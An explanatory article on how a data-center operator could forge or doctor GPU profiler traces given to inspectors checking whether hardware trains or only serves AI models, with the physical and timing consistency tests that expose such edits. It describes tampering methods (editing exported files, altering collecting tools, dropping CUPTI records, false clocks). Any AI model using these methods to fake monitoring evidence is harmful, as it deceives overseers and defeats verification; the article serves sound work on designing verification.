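# Forging and doctoring GPU profiler traces when the inspected party controls the machine

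## What does a GPU profiler trace show, and who produces it?

A GPU profiler trace is a timed record of the work that a program gave to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train and run large AI models. Engineers collect traces to find out why a program runs slowly. Each entry lists one piece of work, when it began and how long it took, and someone who knows AI software can often tell from the entries what the program was doing. An inspector who needs to know whether a data center is training a model or only answering users' requests with a finished one might therefore ask for a trace. The data center's operator would then run the profiler on its own machines and hand over the file.

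### A GPU and the work it does

GPUs began as graphics chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes modern GPUs as massively parallel processors that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, whereas an ordinary processor has a few general-purpose cores. This suits AI because matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in a large language model, according to analyses the paper cites. A GPU sits inside a server, called the host, whose own processor runs the operating system, the drivers and the AI program and sends the GPU its work.

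A kernel is a program that the host launches on the GPU, where thousands of lightweight threads run it together. (It is unrelated to the kernel at the core of the host's operating system.) The host places kernels in a stream, a queue whose items run in order, and continues with other work while the GPU runs them. Kernel names are rarely easy to read. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026), a guide to traces from the AI library PyTorch, shows a single image-filtering layer that reaches the GPU as a kernel called igemm_fwd_gtcx2_nhwc.

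Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a series of steps. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of text through the model and measures how far the model's predictions fall from the real text. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer then updates the weights. In the simplest version, it replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the weight's gradient and η is a small constant. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass.

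Serving, also called inference, runs a finished model without changing its weights, so it has no backward pass or optimizer step. In the prefill phase, the GPU processes the prompt many tokens at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a short forward pass for each, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes.

### Why an inspector might want a trace

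The same GPUs can train models and serve them, but an agreement might treat the two differently. Training produces more capable models, while serving lets people use existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. One of its example rules caps the computation used in a training run, since policymakers sometimes treat a run's size as a proxy for the risk of the resulting model. Rahman and Tajdari describe a later proposal, by Scher and co-authors, under which states would monitor training above certain thresholds, restrict or prohibit it, and allow inference. Where to draw the line between restricted and permitted work remains open. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover inference too, along with the further training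 a model receives after its main run.

Enforcing a rule of this kind means telling training from inference on somebody else's machines. Most schemes start from a declaration. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the inspected party labels each workload as training or inference when loading it onto a cluster, and system software then tests the label against the code and the data that the program handles as it runs. Similarly, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the inspector does not trust the declaration and has to check that the GPU runs nothing beyond it, such as hidden training.

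A trace looks like a natural test of such a declaration, because each part of a training step should leave entries in it. It is also much more specific than the lowest-overhead alternative, NVIDIA's management library NVML, which reports coarse readings such as power, temperature and utilization and lists no kernels. Rahman and Tajdari cite a more detailed monitoring system, WAVE, that reads performance counters for each kernel but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *ARGUS* that fine-grained profilers add 5% to 30% overhead and that their own tracing system adds less than 2%. They work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and their system has run for over six months on a production cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. An inspector could thus ask for continuous tracing without taking much of the operator's computing power.

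As of early December 2026, no agreement known to be in force uses profiler traces as evidence, and the closest ones cover other matters. In September, American AI companies signed an accord with the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary standards with independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026 and a board committee review by the end of January 2027, but none of them limits training.

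There is even less between states. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement to talk ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two presidents later agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting includes this. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

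One binding treaty exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe says the treaty aims for consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Overheid.nl's mid-2026 listing, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dates the European Union's ratification to 15 May but gives no date of entry into force. From October 2023 to January 2025, a United States order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers).

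How to use traces in inspections is therefore a design question for agreements that nobody has concluded yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

### Six records from an invented trace

The table below condenses one training step to six records. The numbers are invented and the names simplified. Times are in microseconds (millionths of a second) from the start of the recording.

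| Line | Name | Stream | Start | Duration | Correlation ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy_host_to_gpu | 7 | 1,000 | 50 | 41 |
| 2 | launch_kernel (call on the host) | none | 1,020 | 8 | 42 |
| 3 | matmul_forward | 7 | 1,050 | 300 | 42 |
| 4 | matmul_backward | 7 | 1,352 | 600 | 57 |
| 5 | sum_gradients | 13 | 1,955 | 180 | 63 |
| 6 | optimizer_update | 7 | 2,138 | 90 | 70 |

Line 1 is a memory copy. It moves a batch of text from the host's memory to the GPU's and ends at 1,050.

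Line 2 is a call on the host, so it has no stream. The program makes this call to launch a kernel on the GPU.

Line 3 is that kernel. The correlation ID, 42 in both lines, links the call to the work it launched. The host made the call at 1,020, but the kernel started only at 1,050, because the copy was ahead of it in stream 7. (Every other piece of GPU work in the table has a host call behind it as well; the table omits those calls.)

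Line 4 is the backward pass. It takes twice as long as the forward pass in line 3, which matches the ratio Rahman and Tajdari give.

Line 5 runs on a different stream, as communication between GPUs usually does. It adds up the gradients that several GPUs computed on their own batches. Stream 7 stays empty from 1,952 to 2,138 because the optimizer cannot start without the sums.

Line 6 updates the weights. This record would interest an inspector most of the six, because a program that only serves a model doesn't need to run an optimizer.

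Real traces are harder to read because the forward and backward passes call the same GPU libraries, so similar kernels turn up in both, AMD explains. The passes are easier to tell apart on the host's side of the trace, where PyTorch runs the backward pass on a separate thread with a name such as pt_autograd_0. For each kernel, a trace gives the start, duration and stream, but nothing about the individual GPU threads inside it or the numbers they handle. PyTorch can also record the shapes of each operation's input arrays, which helps a reader match the records to a particular model, but only if the person running the profiler turns that option on.

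### How the file comes into being

On NVIDIA's chips, the GPU records in most traces come from the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, or CUPTI (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs). NVIDIA's *CUPTI*, the overview page of the manual, describes it as a dynamic library, a file of code that a program loads while it runs. CUPTI therefore works from inside the program under observation. Despite its name, a "profiler trace" is a product of tracing, which the overview describes as collecting the times and descriptions of calls, kernels and copies. The overview uses "profiling" for measuring performance within kernels, which may require running them several times.

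A profiling tool first tells CUPTI which kinds of activity to record and registers two functions of its own, as the *Usage* chapter of NVIDIA's manual explains. CUPTI calls the first function when it needs an empty buffer, a block of memory for which NVIDIA suggests a size of 1 to 10 MB. While the program runs, CUPTI fills the buffer with activity records, each describing one kernel, copy or call. When the buffer is full and every record in it has its timestamps, CUPTI calls the second function to pass the buffer to the tool, and the records are then ordinary data in the tool's memory. CUPTI does this on a separate worker thread so that it disturbs the program little.

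Even an honest trace can have flaws. CUPTI does not guarantee the order of records within a buffer, and if the tool supplies empty buffers too slowly, it never receives some records. A tool can also force an early delivery, which may include unfinished records. Missing entries alone do not prove that anyone cheated. Two other features matter more for an inspection. A tool can attach CUPTI to a running program and detach it repeatedly, so a trace covers only the period chosen by the person running the tool. CUPTI also accepts only one subscribing tool at a time within a program, so an inspector cannot count on running a second profiler alongside the operator's.

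PyTorch's profiler, for example, uses CUPTI to trace kernels on NVIDIA GPUs, according to its reference page, *torch.profiler* (2020). PyTorch records the host's operations itself and uses correlation IDs to link them to the GPU's work. PyTorch's *Profiler Integration* (2025) describes this arrangement for makers of other chips. The user decides what the trace includes. A schedule selects the training steps to record; in one of PyTorch's examples, the profiler skips a step, warms up during the next and records the two after that. The user can also limit the recording to certain kinds of activity, such as memory copies without kernels, and add custom labels to the trace.

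The result is a file in JSON, a plain-text format that any editor can open. In each record, the "ts" field holds the start time, "dur" the duration and, for GPU work, "tid" the stream. The format has no built-in protection against tampering, and a person or a program can change records at several points before they reach the file, or afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues count 10,000 to 100,000 kernel events per GPU per minute, and about 10 MB of raw trace records for each GPU process at every training step. Their system reduces this to a 2.7 KB statistical summary for routine use and keeps the full traces in storage. An inspector who received only summaries would have much less to cross-check.

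### Tenants and operators

How reliable a trace is as evidence depends on who might want to change it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents time on GPUs and controls only its own programs. The cloud company controls the hardware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers), and can observe the tenant's work from outside the tenant's programs. A hardware operator owns or runs the machines and controls the full software stack, including job scheduling, so an outside regulator has no cloud company to ask for a second account.

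In an inspection under an international agreement, the adversary is the machine's operator. Scher and Thiergart take the main threat to be well-resourced states, which could employ people who know the drivers and profiling libraries as well as their makers do. The ordinary monitoring tools on the machine are much less useful against such an operator. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-center GPU, has no sealed log of its use, and that a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's detector reads NVML, and they concede that against an operator it needs special hardware, both to protect the readings and to stop the operator from sending the monitor false ones. Software alone cannot guarantee either. A trace is no more trustworthy, since its records pass through the operator's software all the way from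 the driver to the disk.

The operator is least likely to control the GPU's firmware, the low-level code on the chip, because NVIDIA signs it. Monfared and colleagues still consider a setting in which someone has modified both the firmware and the host.

An operator with full control of the host's software could use a trace to deceive an inspector in four ways. It could remove or change the entries that point to training. It could give training kernels the names of serving kernels, leaving their order and timing unchanged. It could replay an old trace as if it were current, or submit one generated by a simulator. Or it could run a permitted workload as a decoy and submit its genuine trace, while the forbidden training takes place on other GPUs or at another time.

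## What must be true of any genuine trace?

A genuine trace records events on a physical machine, so its records must be consistent with one another and with the hardware's limits. For example, a kernel cannot start before the host launches it, and it cannot do arithmetic faster than the chip allows. An operator who alters one record can therefore make it conflict with others, and an operator who invents a whole trace has to satisfy every constraint at once. The table lists seven relations that hold in any genuine trace and the evidence an inspector needs to test each one.

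| Relation | Evidence for the test |
|---|---|
| A launch call comes before its kernel, and kernels in one stream do not overlap | The file |
| Correlation IDs join host calls to GPU work | The file and the profiler's settings |
| No kernel beats the chip's arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth | The file with array shapes, the number format and the chip's specifications |
| Memory use fits the declared job | Allocation records or separate memory readings, and the model's configuration |
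| A joint operation appears on every GPU that takes part | The files from all of those GPUs |
| The work matches requests, tokens, network traffic and power | Server logs and outside measurements |
| Timings vary from step to step | The file, and earlier files to catch reuse |

The order of lines in the file is not evidence in any of these tests. CUPTI does not guarantee the order of records within a buffer, and since CUDA 13.0 it has by default requested a separate buffer for each host thread that generates records, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI. A genuine trace may therefore list a kernel before the call that launched it. A sorted file isn't evidence of authenticity either, because any program can sort records. The inspector should sort the records by start time before testing them.

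### Order in time

To launch a kernel, the host writes a request into a command buffer, an area of memory from which the GPU takes its instructions. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains that the launch call returns immediately. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel9*, the reference page for one version of the kernel record, lists the times when the host queued the kernel in the command buffer, when the host submitted that buffer to the GPU, and when the kernel started and ended. These times have to come in that order, and none can precede the start of the host's call. CUPTI does not collect the first two by default, but an inspector who asks for them gets two more times per kernel that a forger has to keep consistent.

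A second constraint is that the items in a stream run in order, so two kernels in the same stream cannot overlap, although kernels in different streams may. The inspector can check this with the file alone by sorting each stream's kernels by start time and looking for any that begin before the previous one ends. The default stream, which a program uses when it names no other, is stricter. According to NVIDIA, an operation there waits for all earlier work in every stream, and later work in any stream waits for it, though CUDA also lets a program create streams that are exempt from this rule.

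Small violations can be innocent, because the host and the GPU have separate clocks and CUPTI converts GPU times to host time. According to the release notes, CUDA 12.6 and its updates made this conversion more accurate and fixed activity durations that wrongly included the time spent requesting a buffer. A later note describes a bug that could produce kernel timestamps of zero, though CUPTI also reports zero for both start and end when it could not collect the times. How much error to tolerate therefore depends on the software version. An offset shared by all kernels suggests a clock conversion error, but that is a poor explanation if only one kernel among thousands starts 200 microseconds before its call.

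### Links between calls and kernels

Correlation IDs let the inspector match every kernel to its launch call and every launch call to its kernel. If an operator deletes a training kernel but not its launch call, the call has no matching kernel. Deleting both removes that contradiction but still leaves idle time in the stream.

According to NVIDIA's manual, CUPTI can also store a record that links its own correlation ID to an ID from a higher-level library. It keeps these external IDs separately for each host thread. A kernel should therefore trace back to a call, and the call to a library operation on the same thread. The call should start and end while that operation was running.

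Genuine traces can contain broken links too. Since CUDA 12.5, a tool can restrict which host calls it traces, so the host call that launched a kernel may be missing. Before version 12.8, CUPTI sometimes produced link records for calls even when the tool had switched off call tracing. CUDA graphs, which are prepared sets of GPU operations that the host can launch with one call, are another exception. The record for each kernel in a graph carries the graph's ID and the ID of the kernel's place in it. Since version 13.0, the record also shows whether the GPU itself launched the graph. If it did, the inspector should not expect an ordinary host call.

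An inspector needs the profiler's settings and version along with the trace file. An overloaded or filtered profiler can miss calls evenly throughout a recording, but gaps concentrated just after each forward pass need an explanation.

The CUDA version also determines which fields a raw record has. CUDA 13.1 added the kernel's launch priority, for example, so raw records from that version should include it. Raw records also list the size of the kernel's thread grid and the registers and memory each thread needs, and these values should be plausible for the named kernel. Inspectors have reason to ask for the raw records because a condensed trace keeps few of these details.

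### A running example

We illustrate the remaining relations with numbers for a language model that has 8 billion parameters (weights) in 32 layers and runs on one H100. Each weight is stored in 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes. We calculated all results for this model ourselves from published specifications and formulas.

The chip's advertised speed needs checking first because it assumes sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when a matrix has them in a suitable pattern. NVIDIA's product page gives the H100 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a starred 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) in 16-bit precision. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that starred rates are half as high without sparsity, so the peak for ordinary dense matrices is about 989 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2022) listed the two rates separately when it announced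 the chip, with preliminary values of 1,000 and 2,000 teraFLOP/s. An inspector who used the advertised number would make the limit twice as loose as it should be.

Multiplying an N-by-P matrix by a P-by-M matrix takes about 2NPM operations, because each of the NM outputs needs P multiplications and about as many additions. In training, if N is the number of tokens and the second matrix holds PM weights, the forward pass takes 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass takes 4 more, for a total of 6, because it needs two products of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives this count, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split.

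| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Arithmetic in one training step | 6 × 8 billion × 16,384 tokens | 786 trillion operations |
| Training step at full peak | 786 ÷ 989 | 0.80 s |
| Training step at 40% of peak | 786 ÷ (0.4 × 989) | 2.0 s |
| Its forward pass | one third | 0.66 s |
| Its backward pass | two thirds | 1.33 s |
| Reading all weights once | 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 ms |

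The 40% is an assumption about how efficiently the software uses the chip. The count also leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention adds a fraction of about T/8D to the count in training, where T is the sequence length and D is the model's width. For a width of 4,096 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, this is about 6%.

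### The chip's speed limits

A kernel must run for at least as long as its arithmetic takes at the chip's peak rate, and at least as long as its data takes to move at full memory bandwidth. If the trace includes array shapes, the inspector can compute a minimum duration for each matrix multiplication. Multiplying a 16,384-by-4,096 matrix by a 4,096-by-4,096 one takes 550 billion operations, so the H100 needs at least 0.56 ms in 16-bit precision. If the trace records 0.2 ms for that multiplication, then the record is false or the declared shapes or number format are wrong. The same test works on whole steps. An H100 needs at least 0.80 s to train the example model on 16,384 tokens, unless it uses sparsity or a smaller number format.

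The test catches only work that appears to finish faster than the chip allows, whether the operator invented the timings or squeezed the work into too short a time. It can't rule out slow timings, because a program can always run slower than the chip allows. It also can't detect an operator who renames the example's backward pass and leaves the 1.33 s unchanged.

Decoding reaches the memory-bandwidth limit first. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates the time per decode step on one GPU as the larger of the time to read all the weights from memory and the time to do the arithmetic for every request in the batch. The H100's on-chip cache holds only 50 MB, so the GPU has to reread nearly all of the example's 16 GB of weights at each step, which takes at least 4.8 ms. By this formula, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory read only above about 295 simultaneous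 requests. With a single request, the GPU would use about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic rate.

At each step, the GPU must also read the cached keys and values, which are intermediate results that the serving program stores for each token so far to avoid recomputing them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the size of this cache as 2 × bytes per number × head size × key-value heads × layers × tokens (heads are parallel parts of the attention operation). With 8 key-value heads of size 128 in each layer, the example model stores 131 KB per token, or about 1.1 GB for a request with 8,192 tokens of context. Serving 32 such requests at once means reading 34 GB of cache and 16 GB of weights per step, which takes at least 15 ms. A trace showing this batch advancing every 5 ms would contradict its own declaration.

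These limits hold only for the declared setup. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the reading time to 2.4 ms. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so the GPU may have less to read. Splitting the model across GPUs also divides the reading, though the GPUs must then exchange results several times per layer. Erdil cites a 2024 measurement of about 400 tokens per second, or 2.5 ms per token, for Llama 3 8B, a model of the example's size, at the hosting company Fireworks. Fireworks presumably split the model, stored it in fewer bits, or did both. An inspector who applied the 4.8 ms limit without asking about the setup would accuse an honest operator.

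Adding GPUs cannot shorten a step indefinitely. In Erdil's simplified model, the delay from exchanging results grows with the number of GPUs, so beyond some number each step gets slower. In the example, the fastest step takes about 1.0 ms, on about 11 GPUs. This assumes that messages travel around a ring of GPUs with a delay of 1 microsecond per hop and that each layer needs four exchanges in sequence. Other network layouts and model designs would change the minimum, so a trace with faster steps is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove forgery.

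### Memory in use

Serving the example model takes 16 GB for weights and about 1.1 GB of key-value cache for each request with 8,192 tokens of context. If the operator declares eight such requests at a time, the job should take about 25 GB. The cache size depends on the model's design. A 13-billion-parameter model in How To Scale Your Model needs 6.7 GB for a context of this length because it has 40 key-value heads per layer, and would need a fifth of that with 8. The inspector therefore has to know the model's configuration, and should ideally check it against the weights.

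Training needs more memory. The program holds a gradient for each weight, and common optimizers also keep two running averages per weight. In 32-bit precision, a common format, those averages take 8 bytes per weight, or 64 GB for the example. Together with the 16 GB of weights, they fill the H100's memory and leave no room for gradients, so the training step does not fit on one H100. How To Scale Your Model reports 40 GB for the weights and 100 GB for the optimizer's data of the 13-billion-parameter model, which scales to about 86 GB for the example. An operator could split the model across GPUs or keep the averages in 16 bits, which brings weights, gradients and averages to 64 GB.

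The program must also store or recompute the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. The same book's rough formula puts them at another 86 GB for 16,384 tokens if the program saves all of them. Saving one set per layer takes about 4 GB, but recomputing the rest takes roughly another forward pass and lengthens the step from 2.0 s to about 2.7 s. The running example leaves this out, but a training declaration with little memory use and no recomputation would be contradictory.

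Memory bandwidth also sets a minimum time for the optimizer. If everything is stored in 16 bits, the GPU reads 64 GB of weights, gradients and averages and writes back 48 GB of updated weights and averages, so one update takes at least 33 ms.

These numbers make total memory use look like stronger evidence than it is. About 45 requests with long contexts would fill the same 64 GB as the compact training setup, and programs often reserve large blocks of memory before they need them. The inspector needs to know the number and length of the declared requests to check that the total fits them. CUPTI can record memory allocations and their sizes if the profiling tool enables it. On ordinary Linux servers, since CUDA 12.6, it can also attribute each allocation to the software library that made it. If the trace file lacks these records, the inspector needs separate memory readings.

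### Operations that several GPUs share

Large jobs run on many GPUs, which combine their results through collective operations. In an all-reduce, each GPU contributes an array and receives the sum of all the arrays. No GPU can finish before the last one has contributed its data, so the operation has to appear in the trace of every participant, with the same array size and overlapping times. If one trace shows the all-reduce and the others do not, at least one of them is false or incomplete.

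This test requires traces from every GPU in the job, so an operator can avoid it by submitting only a sample. The traces must also include the size of each operation. Since CUDA 13.0, CUPTI can decode the annotations that NVIDIA's communications library, NCCL, adds to its operations. Clocks differ between servers, so the start and end times will not match exactly, but the offset between two clocks should drift slowly. If it jumps from one all-reduce to the next, the records may come from different runs.

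The size of an operation is better evidence of the job than its presence, because GPUs that serve a divided model also use all-reduces. By Erdil's count, the example has up to 128 all-reduces per decode step. Each is about 260 KB for 32 requests if the GPUs exchange one vector of 4,096 numbers per request. Training the same model with a full copy on each GPU requires summing the gradients of all 8 billion weights, or 16 GB per step.

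The links between GPUs have a speed limit as well. NVIDIA rates the H100's NVLink connections at 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction, so a GPU needs at least 36 ms to receive 16 GB of summed gradients. This assumes the NVLink switches do the summing, which they can. If the GPUs pass the data around a ring instead, eight of them need about 62 ms.

Tiny operations also have a minimum duration, but it is harder to determine. The web version of Erdil's paper, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for an all-reduce on an eight-GPU NVIDIA server, even for a single byte. At that rate, 128 all-reduces per decode step would take 3.8 ms, more than the 2.5 ms Fireworks achieved for an entire token. Small groups of GPUs can use fewer all-reduces, and NCCL has faster methods for small messages, so the inspector should not treat 30 microseconds as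 a hard limit.

### Matching the work to the world outside the GPU

A serving job's kernels have to correspond to the prompts it received and the tokens it produced. Suppose the trace shows the example model running a 15 ms decode step for 32 requests without pause. That is 4,000 steps and 128,000 tokens a minute. The server's logs should contain about that many output tokens, and the prompt lengths should match the prefill work. If the logs contain only a tenth of the tokens, the GPU was doing something else or running mostly empty batches. For a training job, the corresponding quantity is the amount of text processed, which at 2.0 s per step is about 708 million tokens a day for one GPU.

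The difference is much larger in network traffic. At about four bytes per token, the answers in that minute come to roughly half a megabyte. If two servers each trained a copy of the example model and summed their gradients over the network at every step, each would send at least 16 GB every two seconds, or about 480 GB in a minute, unless the operator compressed the gradients. The GPU's power draw is another check, since it should rise and fall with the activity in the trace.

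A trace can be compared with request logs, which are not part of the trace file, but an operator who controls the machine could write those logs to match. The comparison is much stronger when the operator does not control the other record, such as a customer's copy of the answers or readings from an independent meter.

### Variation from step to step

CUPTI records kernel times in nanoseconds, and on a real machine those times vary from one repetition to the next. A host thread may wait because the command buffer is full. The GPU may idle while a function runs on the host, which NVIDIA describes as one source of "device bubbles" in a stream. In confidential computing, a hardware mode that shields a workload from the host, the system periodically changes its encryption keys and halts all traffic that uses the old ones. Newer versions of CUPTI can record each of these interruptions. An inspector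 should therefore expect gaps in a long trace, and if the operator enabled the relevant records, the trace should include the causes of some of them.

A genuine trace can be regular, but long sequences of kernel durations almost never repeat exactly. Training steps usually process batches of the same shape, so their kernels take similar times from one step to the next. Serving varies more, since prompts and answers differ in length. If a step had 1,000 kernels, and each took one of ten equally likely durations independently of the others, two steps would agree on every duration about once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ comparisons. Real delays are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but a long sequence that repeats exactly still almost certainly means that someone copied records. The inspector can look for copies within one file, and across files if earlier submissions are still available.

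An operator could respond by adding random noise to copied times, but real delays are correlated. If one GPU is late for an all-reduce, all the others wait for it, and a drop in the chip's clock speed slows many kernels in a row. Noise added to each kernel separately has neither pattern, which is clearest when the inspector compares traces from several GPUs. To judge how much variation is normal, the inspector would need reference recordings from the same type of machine running the same software, ideally made under the inspector's supervision.

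## Where can records be changed between the GPU and the inspector's file?

A record passes through several layers of software on its way to the inspector, and the operator controls almost all of them. Line 4 of the invented trace, for example, records the backward pass that ran from 1,352 to 1,952 microseconds. A program on the host requested the kernel, and the driver, the software that operates the GPU, passed the request to the GPU. The GPU read its own clock when the kernel started and again when it ended, and stored both readings in memory. CUPTI collected the readings, converted them to host time and added the kernel's name, stream and correlation ID, all of which come from software on the host. It then delivered the record to the collecting tool, such as PyTorch's profiler, which wrote it to a JSON file.

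The operator can try to change the record at any of these points. The table starts with the file, where a change takes the least effort, and works back to the chip. The effort estimates are rough judgments because nobody has published measurements.

| Point | Who controls it | What a change needs | Relations most at risk | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exported file | Operator | Any account that can write to the file; seconds for one record, days or weeks for a program that keeps a long trace consistent | All seven | Conflicts with raw records or with other GPUs' files |
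| Collecting tool | Operator | An ordinary account and a programmer; days or weeks | Links, shared operations, outside records | Conflicts with a second tool's records |
| CUPTI library | NVIDIA writes it, the operator installs it | An ordinary account and a CUDA specialist; weeks or months | Speed limits, shared operations, outside records | A library file that differs from NVIDIA's release |
| Driver and operating system | NVIDIA writes the driver, the operator installs both | Administrator rights and several specialists; months | Speed limits, shared operations, outside records | Altered driver files, if the inspector can read the disk without the operator's software |
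| GPU firmware | NVIDIA signs it | NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the signature check | Outside records | An attestation that lists unexpected firmware |
| Clock and event hardware | NVIDIA fixes it in manufacture | Physical alteration of the chip | Outside records | Damage or differences under examination |

An operator has no reason to tamper at a lower layer of the system than the inspection requires. If the inspector receives only the file, the operator can edit it and leave the rest of the machine untouched.

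### Editing the exported file

The operator can change one number in the file in a few seconds. Suppose they want to disguise the backward pass by halving its duration, so that it no longer takes twice as long as the forward pass. The next table gives each kernel's start and end times before the change, after that edit alone, and after the operator also moves the later kernels to close the gap.

| Kernel | Genuine | One duration changed | Later kernels moved too |
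|---|---|---|---|
| matmul_forward | 1,050–1,350 | 1,050–1,350 | 1,050–1,350 |
| matmul_backward | 1,352–1,952 | 1,352–1,652 | 1,352–1,652 |
| sum_gradients | 1,955–2,135 | 1,955–2,135 | 1,655–1,835 |
| optimizer_update | 2,138–2,228 | 2,138–2,228 | 1,838–1,928 |

The single edit makes the GPU look idle for 303 microseconds, from 1,652 to 1,955, where the genuine trace has a gap of 3 microseconds. One such gap might have an ordinary cause, because a GPU sometimes waits for the host. But here a gap would follow every backward pass in the recording, and an independent power meter with fine enough resolution would show high power draw throughout it.

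Moving the later kernels closes the gap but makes this trace conflict with those from the other GPUs. Those traces still show the gradient sum running from 1,955 to 2,135 microseconds, and no GPU can finish a shared sum 120 microseconds before the others start it. To remove the conflict, the operator has to edit the trace of every GPU in the job.

The operator also has to edit the records of the host's calls. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Get launch kernel response time by CUPTI*, computes a kernel's response time as its start minus the start of the call that launched it. The invented trace omits the optimizer's call, but suppose the host made it at 1,900. The response time is then 238 microseconds in the genuine trace and −62 in the edited one, so the kernel appears to start before the call that launched it. To fix this, the operator has to move the call earlier, and then the PyTorch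 operation around it.

The edited step is also 300 microseconds shorter, so every later step in the file has to begin earlier. A recording of 10,000 such steps would shrink from about 12.3 seconds to 9.3. An inspector who knows when the recording began and ended can tell that three seconds are missing.

Halving an operation's recorded duration doubles its apparent speed. A backward pass that ran at 40% of the chip's peak then appears to run at 80%, which is suspiciously fast but possible. One that ran above 50% appears to exceed the peak.

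A competent programmer would automate these repairs. At the rate Zhou and colleagues counted on Tencent's cluster, one GPU produces between 14 million and 144 million kernel events a day, too many to edit by hand. A finished program can process a long trace with almost as little effort as a short one. But the program cannot repair conflicts with records that the operator has already handed over or never held, so an inspector benefits from collecting all the GPUs' files at once, soon after the recording ends.

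An edited file carries no mark of the change, and the operator's system sets the file's date. Comparing it with the raw records helps only if the operator has not edited those as well. Some differences will not come from tampering, since ordinary tools shorten, combine and annotate records before writing them. The inspector therefore needs a description of each processing step and a copy of the program that performs it.

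### Changing the collecting tool

A tool that alters records before writing them leaves no unaltered file to find. The operator can write such a tool or modify an existing one with ordinary programming skill and no special rights on the machine, because PyTorch's profiler is open source and NVIDIA offers a version of CUPTI for Python.

CUPTI gives the tool wide control over which records are kept, even without tampering. According to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Activity API*, the reference manual for this part of the library, a tool can decline to supply an empty buffer, and CUPTI may then drop records. CUPTI counts the records it loses this way, but the tool reads the count, and reading it resets it to zero. A tool can also receive every record and discard some afterwards, which does not affect the count. Kernels missing from a trace with a count of zero are therefore more suspicious than kernels missing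 from one with a high count. Because a dishonest operator could use a high count as an excuse for missing kernels, inspection rules could void any trace with dropped records. An honest operator can supply more buffers and try again.

Tools can now also leave out individual fields. Since CUDA 13.2, they have been able to choose which fields their records contain. NVIDIA presents this as a way to save memory, and the feature left beta in CUDA 13.3. A genuine trace may therefore lack the fields an inspector wants to compare, unless the rules require complete records. The tool also supplies the external IDs that link calls to PyTorch operations. An inspector can use these IDs to find inconsistencies in a trace, but matching IDs are only as trustworthy as the tool that supplied them.

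Since CUDA 11.6, a client can also supply its own timestamps by registering a function that returns the time, which CUPTI uses in place of its normal clock. For a call on the host, CUPTI runs this function when the call occurs. For a kernel, the GPU still records the start and end on its own clock, and CUPTI uses the client's function when it converts those readings to host time.

The conversion limits what a false clock can do. CUPTI uses linear interpolation. If it has read both clocks at two moments, it places every GPU reading g between them at host time

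h₁ + (g − g₁) × (h₂ − h₁) / (g₂ − g₁),

where g₁ and g₂ are the GPU's readings at the two moments and h₁ and h₂ are the host's. Suppose the GPU's clock advances by 2,000 microseconds while the tool's function claims that only 1,000 have passed. The backward pass shrinks from 600 microseconds to 300, but the forward pass shrinks from 300 to 150, so the ratio between them survives. Calls on the host use the same false clock and stay in order. A false clock can therefore move a whole recording to another date or make a job look faster than it was, but it is a poor way to hide training. The result may break the chip's speed limits, and it will disagree with any clock outside the machine.

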